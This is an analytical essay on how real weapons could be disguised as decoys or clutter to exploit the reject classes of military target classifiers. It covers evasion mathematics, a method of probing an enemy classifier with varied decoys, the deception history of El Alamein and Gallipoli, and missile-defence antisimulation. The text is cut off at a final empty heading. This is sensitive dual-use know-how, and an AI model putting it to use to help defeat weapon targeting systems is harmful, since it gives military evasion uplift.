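# Disguising real military equipment as decoys or clutter to exploit the reject classes of target classifiers

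## Target classifiers and the objects they are taught to ignore

A target classifier is software that assigns an object seen by a sensor to a category such as tank, truck or decoy. Armed forces use it to search more imagery than people could look through and, in some missiles, to choose what to hit. The classifier must ignore many of the objects on a battlefield, including rocks, sheds, wrecks, civilian vehicles and any dummy equipment an opponent may add. Designers therefore give it one or more outputs that mean "not a target", called reject classes.

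An opponent who knows about the reject class can try to get real equipment assigned to it. Once an army's observers learn to tell dummy guns from real ones and its gunners stop shelling the dummies, a real gun is safest when it looks like a dummy. British artillery exploited this at Munassib during the Second Battle of El Alamein in 1942. To use the same trick against a classifier with a decoy category, the real weapon has to look fake enough for the program to dismiss it. There is little public evidence that anyone has deliberately done this to a classifier in service, but the parts of the system that the trick would exploit are much better documented.

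### From sensor image to decision

The open literature covers synthetic aperture radar most fully. This radar builds a detailed ground image from echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces the classical three-stage recognition design to Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, in 1993. Prescreening quickly scans a large scene, discards regions that obviously hold no target and passes on candidate patches. Discrimination examines those patches more closely and separates real targets from false alarms caused by natural clutter. Classification then extracts features from the remaining patches, such as the layout of the strongest radar reflections, and picks a category or even a specific model. Splitting the work this way reduces computation, because the amount of data falls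 from stage to stage as the processing becomes more complex (El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues, 2018, *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery*).

The usual prescreener slides a small window across the image. It estimates the local background from a ring of pixels at the window's edge, separated from the centre by a guard ring wide enough to keep the object out of the estimate. It flags the centre if it is brighter than such a background would plausibly produce, using a threshold set by the false-alarm rate the designer will tolerate. El-Darymli and colleagues note that many of these detectors model only the background and contain no description of a target. The prescreener therefore passes on whatever does not fit the background, but the classifier may reject a patch that resembles none of the known targets. A disguised weapon can therefore pass the first stage easily and still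 be rejected at classification.

A classifier gives an image patch x a score p(k | x) for each category k of K target categories, scaled so that it reads as a probability. The simplest rule picks the category with the highest score, so it labels every patch as some target, even a patch that shows a shed.

Weapons differ in how they use the label. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes one that acts on it automatically, the British anti-vehicle missile Brimstone. In its fire-and-forget mode, Brimstone searches a pre-programmed area with a high-resolution 94 GHz imaging radar, and recognition algorithms use the images to pick out the vehicles to strike. Other systems show the label to an operator, who decides. In both cases a rejection probably matters more than it seems to, because an automatic weapon passes over the rejected object, and an operator who sees only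 the candidates the software kept won't know there is a rejection to overrule.

### Why designers add a reject class

Of the reasons to teach a classifier to ignore decoys, wasted ammunition is the easiest to quantify. *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000) works through an example from missile defence. It was written by a group of physicists and engineers convened by the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who opposed the American system then planned. In the example, an attacker with ten missiles launches two nuclear warheads and 500 decoys against a defence with 250 interceptors. If the defence cannot tell the objects apart, it has less than a 50 percent chance of hitting each warhead, and at least one warhead gets through at least three times in four. Firing every interceptor also leaves none for a second salvo. The calculation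 rests on the group's own pessimistic premise that sensors discriminate no better than chance, but it shows why a defender would highly value a filter that removes even some of the decoys.

Clutter also creates a need for a reject class, even when no one is trying to deceive the classifier. A classifier trained only on K target types labels every object as one of them, under what researchers call the closed-set assumption. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021), in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition*, describe how this can fail in classifiers that draw a boundary between categories and measure confidence by distance from it. An object unlike anything in the training data may lie very far from the boundary and so be mislabeled with very high confidence. Open-set recognition tries to fix this by developing classifiers that distinguish between known categories and also reject objects from categories that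 were not in the training data.

Target classifiers may also need to exclude civilians. *Dual Mode Brimstone Missile Proves Itself in Combat*, a trade-press account from Defense Media Network, reports that a school bus full of children and a pickup truck full of insurgents look much the same on the missile's radar. The rules of engagement therefore required a person to watch the attack until impact, and the manufacturer added a laser seeker so that an operator could steer the missile. Versions with both seekers entered service in 2008. Where a sensor can distinguish civilian vehicles, the classifier should clearly have a category for them, and few people would want a designer to leave it out. This makes the problem awkward, because the opponent is exploiting a feature that exists for good reasons.

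### Three ways to reject

The most direct design adds a category. Beside the K targets the designer trains one more on examples of whatever the system should ignore, and the rule becomes:

reject x if the highest-scoring category among 1, …, K, K+1 is K+1.

The extra category is a decoy class if its training examples are fake equipment, and a background class if they are empty fields, buildings and parked cars. Mahdavi and Carvalho list a family of neural networks that use a background class. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025), a paper on open-set recognition, also uses the label K+1, but for everything absent from training, so its category has no training examples. The boundary of a trained reject category depends on which examples the designer collected.

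Threshold rejection needs no examples of decoys or clutter. The classifier keeps its K target categories and declines to name anything when the best of them scores poorly:

reject x if max p(k | x) over k = 1, …, K is below τ.

The designer chooses the threshold τ. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* (2016), a dissertation that includes work on radar images of military vehicles, applies a closely related rule. Its classifier runs K separate tests on the patch, each distinguishing one vehicle from everything else, and labels the object an outlier (a confuser vehicle or clutter) if all K values fall below an experimentally chosen threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more outliers but also more real targets, so researchers report the performance of such systems as a curve of detections against false alarms.

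A low top score can have two different causes, however. Mahdavi and Carvalho distinguish rejection for ambiguity, where an object sits between two known categories, from rejection because the object belongs to none of them. For example, a vehicle might score 0.48 as a tank, 0.47 as an armoured personnel carrier and 0.05 as anything else. With τ at 0.6 the rule rejects it, although both likely answers are targets. A system that treats every rejected object as harmless fails to distinguish between the two causes. Mahdavi and Carvalho also warn that an image only slightly different from the training images may fall below the threshold, so ordinary variation in a real target can be enough to cause a rejection.

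The remaining design puts the decision in a separate component, a detector of out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data on which the classifier was trained. In its simplest form the detector learns a function g that is positive in the region where the training data lie and negative elsewhere:

reject x if g(x) < 0.

Such a detector only assesses whether the classifier's answer can be trusted, and it cannot tell a tank from a truck and does not need to. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines the underlying terms. Data are in-distribution when images and labels follow the same joint distribution in use as in training, P_train(X, Y) = P_use(X, Y). In a covariate shift, the images change but the right label for a given image does not. In a semantic shift, the relation between image and label changes, typically because a new category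 has appeared. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, the survey gives a dog in a raincoat against a dark background as an example of covariate shift and a fox as an example of semantic shift.

A dog classifier should still recognize a dog in a raincoat but reject a fox. A tank under a tarpaulin is like the dog in the raincoat, and an unfamiliar make of tractor is like the fox. But the detector receives only the image, and both objects look unfamiliar in it. An opponent who wants the tank rejected is trying to make a covariate shift (a change in a known object's appearance) look like a semantic shift (a new kind of object).

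Designers can combine the three, for instance by training a decoy class and also rejecting any answer below a threshold. The main difference is that the extra class requires pictures of the things to ignore, while the other two can work from pictures of targets alone. This also affects how well each design withstands attack.

### Decoys, confusers and disguises

A decoy is fake equipment deployed to be mistaken for the real thing. Clutter is everything in a scene that is not a target, whether natural or man-made, and it need not be intended to deceive. El-Darymli and colleagues stress that the line between target and clutter depends on the application, and their definition of clutter includes buildings and vehicles.

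A confuser is a real object that resembles a target without being one, and testers use confusers to check whether a classifier can reject non-targets. The standard collection of radar images for this research, from an American programme called MSTAR, contains ten kinds of vehicle along with separate confuser and clutter images. *Discriminative models for robust image classification* describes an early study of rejection that used three of these vehicles as targets, the T-72 tank and two armoured troop carriers. The study used two others as confusers, the D7 bulldozer and the 2S1, a Soviet self-propelled howitzer, so the test counted ignoring a real artillery piece as correct. This is fine as an experiment, but it shows that testers can label an object a confuser whether or not it is dangerous.

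In deception, simulation means making a fake look real. This is difficult because, according to Sessler and colleagues, a replica of a nuclear warhead may have to match the original in shape, radar reflection, temperature and even wobble. Antisimulation instead changes the real object so that it looks like a decoy. The Nautilus Institute's *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System* defines it in nearly those words. Antisimulation makes the attacker's task easier because the decoys no longer need to resemble a bare warhead. Cheap decoys are enough if the warhead can be made to look like them.

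Antisimulation can work in two ways. The disguised object may become one of many that the defender cannot tell apart. The defender then knows that a weapon is among them and can still shoot at them all if it has enough ammunition. Alternatively, a filter may reject the disguised object, so that the defender no longer treats it as a suspect. Sessler and colleagues describe a filter of this kind, which they call "bulk filtering". The defence quickly discards objects that match the expected warhead poorly, some after a brief look and some without observing them at all, and it may discard a disguised warhead with them. A reject class in a target classifier does the same job, and the deception considered here relies on this second effect.

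Disguise differs from hiding, in which the sensor or prescreener never detects the object, so there is nothing to classify. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* classes coatings and shapes that reduce a warhead's radar reflection as concealment, and a balloon that envelops a warhead as antisimulation. The boundary is not always clear. CSIS counts chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting strands, as obscuration, whereas Sessler and colleagues treat it as antisimulation when the attacker also releases empty clouds. An object was disguised rather than hidden if the defender's system detected it and then dismissed it. In that case, a designer can choose to have the system keep the detection, with its position and score.

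Misnaming means that the classifier detects the object but labels it as the wrong target. The ten MSTAR vehicles include the ZIL-131, a military truck, and *Discriminative models for robust image classification* treats all ten as target classes. If such a classifier labels a T-72 as a ZIL-131, the tank is still on the list of things to strike, perhaps with a lower priority or a less suitable munition. If the designer had left trucks off the target list, or put them in a category to be spared, the same disguise would have protected the tank. Whether a disguise leads to misnaming or rejection thus depends partly on the disguise itself and partly on how the designer defined the labels.

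This raises the question of whether a reject class gives an opponent something new and well defined to imitate, beyond what ordinary camouflage offered. If it does, what can designers do about it without going back to a system that fires at dummies, sheds and school buses?

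## What a reject class offers an adversary

Suppose an adversary has a real tank and a limited budget for altering it, and his enemy's target classifier has a decoy class. He wants the classifier to label the tank a decoy. Let x be the tank's normal appearance to the sensor and x′ its appearance after the alteration. Let s_k(x′) be the raw score for target category k, before the classifier scales the scores into probabilities, and s_D(x′) the score for the decoy class. His problem is then:

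minimize c(x, x′) over all x′ in F(x), subject to s_D(x′) > s_k(x′) for every k = 1, …, K.

Here c(x, x′) is the cost of the alteration, and F(x) is the set of appearances he can physically give a tank that must still drive and fire.

The idea of a minimal evasion comes from work on spam filters and similar detectors. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) adopts Lowd and Meek's term "minimal adversarial cost" for the lowest cost at which any altered object gets past the classifier. The cost is a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The weight is zero for a feature the adversary does not care about and infinite for one he cannot change. For a tank, paint might have a low weight and engine temperature a higher one, while hull length would have a nearly infinite one.

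Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, attacked the object recognition of a humanoid robot called iCub, and they turn the problem round. They fix a limit on the change and maximize the margin by which the wanted category t beats its best rival:

Ω(x′) = s_t(x′) − max s_l(x′) over all l ≠ t.

An attack is error-specific when the adversary wants one particular wrong label and error-generic when any wrong label will do. A tank crew needs the error-specific kind, because the nearest wrong label may be "truck" and the enemy shoots at trucks too. Maximizing the margin also suits a physical disguise better than stopping at the decision boundary, because weather, range and viewing angle all change the image. A tank that only just counts as a decoy from one side may count as a tank from another.

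Against threshold rejection the condition is different:

s_k(x′) < τ for every k = 1, …, K.

The adversary has to get every target score below the limit, but he doesn't have to raise any score. Against a separate out-of-distribution detector, he only needs g(x′) < 0, whatever the target scores are. Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues (2023), in *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks*, call this a false novelty attack, since it makes a known object look unknown. They thought it would probably be harder than making an unknown object look familiar, because the adversary may have to lower several scores at once. One of their attacks therefore minimizes the sum of e^(s_k) over all known categories, instead of only the highest score. They cite Dietterich and Guyer's prediction that raising a single score would be very easy, but only that lowering enough of them was possible.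 In their own tests, false novelty attacks with full access to the network still worked.

This suggests that a decoy class gives the adversary the easier kind of task, since he can make progress by raising one score, though he still has to get it above a tank score that starts high. Enevoldsen and colleagues did not make this comparison because their networks had no category for unknown objects.

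If the designer applies the threshold to scaled probabilities instead of raw scores, the adversary can also try to get a target rejected as ambiguous. The probabilities of the target categories add up to one, so making a tank look more like a truck lowers the probability the classifier assigns to "tank".

### Distances in a linear classifier

An invented example shows how to compare the two designs. A classifier gives an image of a tank raw scores of 4.0 for tank, 1.0 for truck and 2.5 for decoy. The tank score rises by 0.4 for each unit of one feature, such as heat from the engine deck, and the decoy score rises by 0.3 for each unit of another, such as the look of stretched fabric. The truck score depends on neither. The weights, written as (heat, fabric), are (0.4, 0) for tank and (0, 0.3) for decoy.

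Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the distance from an object to the boundary with a rival category in such a classifier. It is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between the two sets of weights:

distance = (4.0 − 2.5) / √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 1.5 / 0.5 = 3.

If the adversary lowers heat by 2.4 units and raises fabric by 1.8, the tank reaches the boundary, where both scores equal 3.04. With slightly more change, the classifier labels the tank a decoy.

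Without the decoy class, the classifier could instead reject anything whose best target score is below 2.0. The truck score is already below that threshold, but the tank score has to fall by 2.0, which takes 2.0/0.4 = 5 units of cooling. In this classifier, the decoy class is therefore easier to reach than the threshold.

The order reverses with other numbers. With a threshold of 3.0, the adversary needs only 1.0/0.4 = 2.5 units of cooling. If the tank's decoy score starts at 0.5 instead of 2.5, the decoy boundary is 3.5/0.5 = 7 units away. Neither design is safer in general, so a designer would have to measure the distances for the actual classifier.

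The number of target categories that respond to the tank also matters. Suppose the tank's truck score were 3.0 and rose by 0.2 for each unit of fabric, perhaps because some trucks have canvas covers. To get under a threshold of 2.0, the adversary would have to lower heat and fabric by 5 units each, a total distance of about 7.1.

The adversary's physical constraints may matter more than any of these distances. Suppose the crew cannot cool the engine deck. With the original scores, they cannot trigger threshold rejection at 2.0, because the tank score depends only on heat. With a decoy class, they can still add 1.5/0.3 = 5 units of fabric, and the classifier will dismiss the tank even though its engine is as hot as before. Threshold rejection requires the adversary to remove evidence of a tank, but a decoy class also lets him succeed just by adding evidence of a decoy.

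Spammers do something similar when they add words common in legitimate mail. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, simulated this against a simple filter. The share of spam it missed rose from 19 to 50 percent, though the result varied a lot between repetitions.

A neural network's decision boundaries are curved, so *DeepFool* works in steps. It approximates the boundaries near the current image as flat, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. This does not guarantee the smallest possible change, but for one large image network the changes averaged only about 0.2 percent of the image's magnitude. The method can alter every pixel freely. A crew with paint and netting has far less control over what a sensor records, so distances measured in pixels are a poor guide to how difficult a physical disguise would be.

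Improvements in open-set recognition may also make the adversary's task easier. Mahdavi and Carvalho describe open space risk, which is roughly the share of the region labeled as a target that lies far from any training example. Designers try to keep it low while still recognizing the training examples. Keeping it low helps stop an unfamiliar tractor from passing as a tank, but it does so by drawing the boundary more tightly around the known tanks, so a real tank needs less alteration to fall outside it.

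### Three cues and a confident dismissal

Distance to a boundary is a poor guide to how confident the classifier will be once the tank has crossed it. A probability model shows that confidence better. The figures below are again invented.

| Cue | Probability on real vehicles | Probability on decoys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hot engine | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fresh tracks | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Crew activity | 0.7 | 0.2 |

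Assume that half of the vehicles are real and that the cues occur independently of each other within each group. (The second assumption is generous, since a vehicle that has just moved will have both a hot engine and fresh tracks.) The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the vehicle is real than if it is a decoy. For a vehicle that shows all three cues it is

(0.9/0.2) × (0.8/0.1) × (0.7/0.2) = 4.5 × 8 × 3.5 = 126,

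so the model rates the vehicle 99 percent real. If the crew lets the engine cool, sweeps away the tracks and stays out of sight, the ratio becomes

(0.1/0.8) × (0.2/0.9) × (0.3/0.8) ≈ 0.01,

and the model rates the same vehicle 1 percent real.

The model is this confident because it assumes that real vehicles lack cues only by chance. On that assumption, 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.6 percent of real vehicles would lack all three cues, against 57.6 percent of decoys. If the designer instead assumes that 30 percent of real vehicles deliberately hide all three, the share of real vehicles with no visible cues rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.006 = 30.4 percent, and the model gives a vehicle with no visible cues a 35 percent chance of being real. That chance may or may not justify a strike, but few commanders would treat it as proof of a decoy.

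Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, give the general form of this correction. The probability of seeing appearance x′ on a real vehicle is

p(x′ | real) = Σ p(x → x′ | x, real) × p(x | real),

where the sum runs over every original appearance x that the adversary could have turned into x′. Designers can estimate p(x | real) from ordinary training data. The other factor, the probability that he makes this particular change, depends on what he wants and on what he expects the classifier to do. Naveiro and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw many plausible versions of his preferences and beliefs, work out the best alteration for each, and count how often each alteration wins. The pioneering method, by Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, assumed that each side knew all of the other's parameters, and Naveiro and colleagues consider this unrealistic in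 security problems.

The correction only helps if the designer guesses the right disguise. Extending the example to partial disguises gives these ratings:

| Cues hidden | Rated real if the model expects no disguise | Rated real if the model expects 30% to hide all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Engine heat | 78% | 71% |
| Engine heat and tracks | 9% | 6% |
| All three | 1% | 35% |

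A crew facing the corrected model would do best to hide the vehicle's heat and tracks but leave a few soldiers walking about. The corrected model rates that vehicle as slightly less likely to be real than the original model did, because it now assigns a low probability to a disguised vehicle having a visible crew.

Naveiro and colleagues also assume that the adversary alters only his harmful objects, but an army that builds decoys controls the appearance of both its real equipment and its decoys. *Rusia trimite tancuri gonflabile pe front*, a Romanian news report on an investigation by The Telegraph, describes inflatable equipment that Russia imports from China, some of which imitates the heat and radio emissions of real equipment. If the decoys in the example had hot engines 80 percent of the time instead of 20, a cold engine would be weaker evidence of a decoy. The uncorrected model's probability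 that the fully disguised vehicle is real would then rise from 1 percent to 4 percent. The effect is small here, but it gives an army that wants its tanks mistaken for decoys some reason not to make its decoys realistic.

### Whether the evasion target is new

A skeptic could reply that none of this requires a decoy class. Every detector has some background that an object can be mistaken for, and camouflage has always tried to exploit that. The mathematics isn't new either, since the attack is ordinary error-specific evasion in which the attacker wants the label "decoy".

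The skeptic seems right about the mathematics. But much of the research on rejection has treated it as a defense, which has drawn attention away from adversaries who want to be rejected. *When Not to Classify* (2017) points out that several early attacks assumed a classifier that had to choose a known category, and it proposes letting the classifier refuse. It mentions access control, where admitting the wrong person does much more harm than turning away the right one. An intruder gains nothing from being turned away, but a tank crew hiding from a target classifier wants to be rejected.

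Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, observe that studies of robustness with a reject option typically did not penalize a classifier for rejecting an altered input. Their tests on images of handwritten digits show how this can hide a weakness in a defense called CCAT. It rejected only 1.82 percent of unaltered images and did well on the existing measures. Yet 99.30 percent of the test images could be altered to make CCAT reject them without changing any pixel by more than 0.02, a twentieth of the limit used in the test.

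Their own measure does penalize rejection, but less as the alteration grows, because heavily altered inputs can be impossible to classify correctly. This is reasonable for a self-driving car that rejects a badly defaced road sign. It fits a battlefield poorly, since a tank the classifier has ignored is just as dangerous after ten hours of camouflage work as after one. If the penalty stays at its maximum however large the alteration, their measure reduces to the standard one, which counts a rejection as an error.

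In that case their analysis no longer guarantees that a reject option helps, and the option may do harm. The classifier they construct rejects every input within a set distance of a boundary. If the boundary is 3 units from a tank and the classifier rejects everything within 1 unit of it, an adversary who is content with a rejection needs to change the input by only 2 units.

Besides this general weakness, a trained decoy class gives the adversary practical help, first by giving him a definite goal. There are many ways to look like nothing in particular and little to guide him in choosing among them, but a workshop can follow the instruction "look like one of our inflatable tanks".

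The adversary also owns the decoys that his real equipment has to resemble. The classifier's designer presumably trained the decoy class on those decoys, or on imitations of them. The adversary can park a tank beside a decoy, compare them through his own sensor and work on the differences. He even influences future training data, because he decides what his next decoys look like.

Not every reject class gives an adversary something specific to copy. *Open-world Machine Learning* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenMax, which adds a category for unknown objects but computes its score by adjusting the scores of the known categories, so the new category has no examples to copy. The paper also describes outlier exposure, which trains the network to give evenly spread, uncertain scores on a stock of unrelated objects. This method has no decoy label, but an adversary who found out what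 was in the stock could probably copy those objects.

I worry most that the classifier will dismiss real equipment with high confidence. Melis and colleagues tried a rule that refuses an image when no category scores above zero. The rule catches altered images that land far from all the training data, but not those that land among the training examples of the wrong category. For those, they argue, the only remedy is to change the features the network extracts. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey that covers the same experiments, reports that larger changes made the altered images indistinguishable from the chosen category in the network's features, although they still did not look like a different object.

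A designer might send low-scoring objects to an analyst for a second look. This would catch some tanks that merely look strange, but it would miss a tank that the classifier confidently labels a decoy. The iCub experiments used digitally altered pictures of household objects, so they do not show that canvas and paint can cause the same error with a tank.

In practice, a decoy class seems to give an adversary much more to exploit than a plain threshold does, mainly an object to copy and a dismissal that nobody is likely to question.

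### Learning from decoys that the enemy ignores

To exploit a reject class, the adversary has to know that the defender's classifier dismisses decoys, roughly which cues it relies on, and what happens to an object after it is dismissed. Rios Insua and colleagues sort attacks by how much the adversary knows. In a white-box attack, the adversary knows everything about the system, which they say almost never happens, except perhaps with insiders. In a black-box attack, the adversary can submit objects and see the answers but knows nothing about the data, features or algorithm. Most attacks in security settings are gray-box, with partial knowledge. They add that when the defender has to move first, the adversary has time to watch the system and learn. A classifier in service gives the adversary much the same opportunity.

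In theory, an adversary can learn how to evade a detector from its yes-or-no answers alone. Nelson and colleagues start with one object that the detector flags and one that it lets through. The adversary tests an object halfway between them, keeps the half of the gap that contains the boundary, and repeats. Four answers narrow the gap to a sixteenth of its original width. For the broad family of detectors they study, the number of queries needed to find nearly the smallest change that evades detection grows only polynomially with the number of features, and the adversary doesn't have to map the whole boundary. They assume that the adversary knows the features and can make unlimited queries, and that the detector does not change in the meantime.

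*Security Theater* (2018) describes another approach, in which the adversary trains a substitute classifier on the target's answers and then experiments on the substitute as often as he likes. A rough linear substitute can be good enough if he makes up for its errors with a very large number of attempts. This suits a spammer better than an armored brigade, which loses a vehicle and possibly its crew when a disguise fails.

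An army could use its own decoys as the queries, setting out fakes that differ only in whether they have heaters and recording which ones the enemy strikes. If the cold decoys stop drawing fire while the heated ones still do, the enemy has probably learned to dismiss cold vehicles, and the army can try cooling its real tanks.

This procedure is an inference from the theory, and the field reports support only parts of it. The Croatian newspaper article *Neugodno iznenađenje* (Večernji list, 2026) describes a Russian drone strike on a mock F-16 at a Ukrainian airfield in January 2026. The drone's footage became public and showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. The decoy's owner learned that it had drawn a strike and which details gave it away, but could learn nothing from the footage about any fakes that drones had flown past.

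Ukrainian news agency UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* reports fake firing positions along roads, probably meant for drones with machine vision. UNN says there is no reliable data on whether the fakes work. Neither account mentions anyone tracking which fakes the enemy ignored.

Even a careful record of which decoys were struck would be hard to interpret. Suppose the enemy strikes 40 percent of the decoys that its classifier accepts within a week, and 5 percent of those that it rejects. A strike on a decoy is then 8 times as likely if the classifier accepts that kind of decoy, but survival is only 0.95/0.60 ≈ 1.6 times as likely if the classifier rejects it. Starting from even odds, five identical decoys would have to survive, each independently of the others, to bring the odds of rejection to about 10 to 1. The results would also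 depend on the rest of the enemy's system, including analysts who recognize fakes by eye and commanders who are short of ammunition, and the classifier may have changed by the time the army has an answer.

The enemy can watch the experiment too. Nelson and colleagues note that an adversary's intentions are much easier to infer when he builds his queries outward from the object he really wants to get through. A row of tank decoys that differ only in their heaters would be a fairly obvious clue, and an enemy that noticed it could spoil the results by striking a few of the cold ones.

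## Real weapons passed off as fakes at El Alamein and in missile defence

In October 1942 the British Eighth Army set out dummy guns near El Alamein, let the enemy see that they were dummies, and then replaced them with real guns. The swap was a small part of Operation Bertram, a plan to make the German and Italian forces in Egypt expect General Bernard Montgomery's attack further south and later than it came. Geoffrey Barkas ran the camouflage unit that built the props. Later accounts of the dummy guns draw on *The camouflage story* (1952), his memoir of the unit, written with Natalie Barkas. Since 2000, physicists and defence analysts have argued over whether a nuclear warhead could similarly get past interceptors if it were disguised as a decoy.

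### Dummy guns at Munassib

On 15 October, eight days before the battle, Barkas's unit began setting up dummy field guns in the Munassib Depression, towards the southern end of the front. The dummies represented three and a half regiments, or about 84 guns at the full strength of 24 per regiment. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, the unit camouflaged them exactly as it would have hidden a real battery. Dummies in the open would presumably have looked like an obvious lure, so the British left the Germans to discover for themselves that the guns were fake.

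Over the following days the unit let the camouflage fall into disrepair. Real gunners would have mended it because their lives depended on it, so an observer who saw nobody mending it could reasonably conclude that the guns had no crews.

After the battle began, the British replaced the dummies with real guns during the night. The crews kept still through the next day. When Axis tanks attacked at Munassib, the supposed dummies opened fire.

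It is less certain that the Germans had dismissed the guns as fakes. Weapons and Warfare reports that a column of German armour chose to probe a position it took for a harmless decoy, but the account is unsigned and quotes no German record. The tanks could have attacked there for other reasons and run into guns their crews had not noticed. German pilots also had little time to watch the camouflage decay. The Royal Air Force kept German reconnaissance aircraft out of the area from 18 October, three days after work on the dummies began, so soldiers on the ground must have done most of the watching.

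### Tanks under truck covers

Bertram's planners disguised the tanks differently. The army could not hide hundreds of them in open desert, so it filled their assembly area, codenamed Martello, with trucks and dummy vehicles several weeks in advance. It expected the Germans to notice the vehicles, see that nothing came of them and lose interest. Two nights before the attack, the tanks drove in and took the trucks' places. Before dawn each crew covered its tank with a "Sunshield", a canvas canopy in two hinged halves that gave it the outline of a truck. The crews had practised with the canopies and visited their numbered parking places beforehand. Other troops put dummy tanks where the real ones had stood and wiped out the tracks, so the armour still seemed about two days from the front.

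Most accounts put the number of Sunshields at 722, although Weapons and Warfare gives 772. The first prototype was made of wood, needed twelve men to lift it and fell apart on its first trial. Two men could lift half of the canvas version, which looked convincingly like a truck to British pilots flying as low as 500 feet.

Those pilots may have been the only people to test the Sunshield seriously. The tanks reached Martello on the night of 20 October, two days after the Royal Air Force had blocked German reconnaissance. A dust storm wrecked many of the dummy vehicles shortly before the battle, and the Axis command didn't notice that either. After the battle, the captured German general Wilhelm Ritter von Thoma told Montgomery that he had expected the attack in the south and had overestimated Allied strength by at least one armoured division. General Georg Stumme, who commanded in Erwin Rommel's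 absence, had thought the attack was still several weeks away. These mistakes are good evidence that Bertram as a whole worked, but they don't show that any German mistook a tank under a Sunshield for a truck.

At least one observer learned to recognize the combination of disguised tanks and dummies. A wartime bulletin, Lone Sentry's *WWII Tactical and Technical Trends*, reported that tanks in forward areas were covered with steel frames and painted canvas to look like trucks, while cardboard dummy tanks stood in the rear.

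A Sunshield made a tank look like a truck, a familiar object of low priority, whereas the guns at Munassib passed for decoys. If both disguises had fooled a modern target classifier with a decoy class, it would have rejected the guns but might only have misclassified the tanks as trucks.

Barkas's unit had also made a working building look like a wreck during the siege of Tobruk in 1941. It had to protect the town's desalination plant, whose exact position the enemy knew because the Italians had built it. After a bombing raid missed the plant, the camouflage officer Peter Proud and his men painted a black hole over the roof and one wall, demolished a disused chimney and littered the site with rubble and wrecked vehicles. The enemy had good reason to expect a ruin because they had just bombed the plant, and they did not attack it again.

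### Supplying the examples, then swapping them

At Munassib and Martello, the British themselves supplied the objects they wanted the enemy to ignore, much as an attacker might plant examples in a classifier's training data. They waited until the enemy had probably dismissed these objects, then replaced them with real weapons, changing the appearance of the site as little as they could.

The same sequence can hide a retreat. *Deception in War* (Latimer, 2001) describes the evacuation of Gallipoli in December 1915, when British, Australian and New Zealand troops had to leave trenches that were in places only a few yards from the Turkish ones. At Anzac Cove, Major-General Alexander Godley ordered his men to stop firing completely for periods at a time. Any Turks who took the silence for a withdrawal and came into the open would meet heavy fire. The Turks soon decided that the silences were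 bait, and they had already come to that view when the trenches finally fell silent because the men were leaving. The garrison had been shrinking night after night, and on the last night about 5,000 men faced 60,000 at Anzac and neighbouring Suvla. They got away without losing a man. Among other measures, the troops also left behind dummy guns, and rifles rigged to keep firing after the men had gone, so it is hard to say how much the silences contributed.

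Much of this kind of deception probably depends on the enemy relying on an earlier judgement. If the British account of Munassib is right, the Germans had judged the position to be a dummy before the real guns arrived and saw little reason to judge it again. To fool a classifier that assesses every image afresh, a real gun would have to look like a dummy in each new image. But a system that stores a label with a map position, perhaps to save computing time, would be as vulnerable as the German observers were to real guns replacing the dummies.

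The disguise also takes the weapon out of use, and any estimate of whether the trick is worthwhile has to include that loss. The gunners at Munassib held their fire for a day while the battle went on elsewhere. If there were as many real guns as dummies, about 84 guns were out of use, in an army that had opened the battle with just under 1,000. The first shot also gave the disguise away, so it could work only once. The desalination plant, however, could probably keep producing water behind its painted hole.

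### Warheads among empty covers

Staying inactive is almost no disadvantage for a nuclear warhead, because it coasts for most of its flight anyway. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), the engines of an intercontinental missile burn for three to five minutes. A warhead flying from North Korea to the continental United States then coasts through space for about 20 to 30 minutes, in what is called the midcourse phase, and falls through the atmosphere in less than a minute.

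The American Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) system is designed to hit the warhead while it is coasting. A rocket carries a "kill vehicle" towards the approaching objects. The kill vehicle uses its infrared sensor to pick one and destroys it by colliding with it. GMD was still the current midcourse system in April 2026, when the physicist who chaired the society's study described it in a seminar (Lamb (2026), *The Golden Dome Proposal*).

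In missile defence, discrimination means telling lethal re-entry vehicles, which carry the warheads, from the non-lethal decoys and debris that travel with them. Aftergood (2016) quotes this definition from JASON, a scientific advisory panel, in *JASON on BMD Midcourse Discrimination (2010)*.

In space there is practically no air to slow an empty balloon more than a warhead, so both follow the same path. An attacker can put a warhead inside a light cover and release it among many empty covers that look the same from outside. The covers can also differ slightly, presumably so that small peculiarities of the one with the warhead do not stand out. The disguise lasts until the objects meet the atmosphere, where drag slows the lighter, empty covers sooner. The American Physical Society notes that even THAAD, a shorter-range system that can intercept inside the atmosphere, might not be able to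 distinguish the warhead until the last minute of the flight.

A missile attacker doesn't have a week to teach the defender what to ignore, as the gunners at Munassib did. The kill vehicle compares what its sensor records with stored descriptions of what a warhead should look like. To make it reject the warhead altogether, the attacker needs at least a rough idea of those descriptions, but he may not need to know them in detail if he only wants the warhead to be one of many objects that could be real.

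### An easy trick or a costly one

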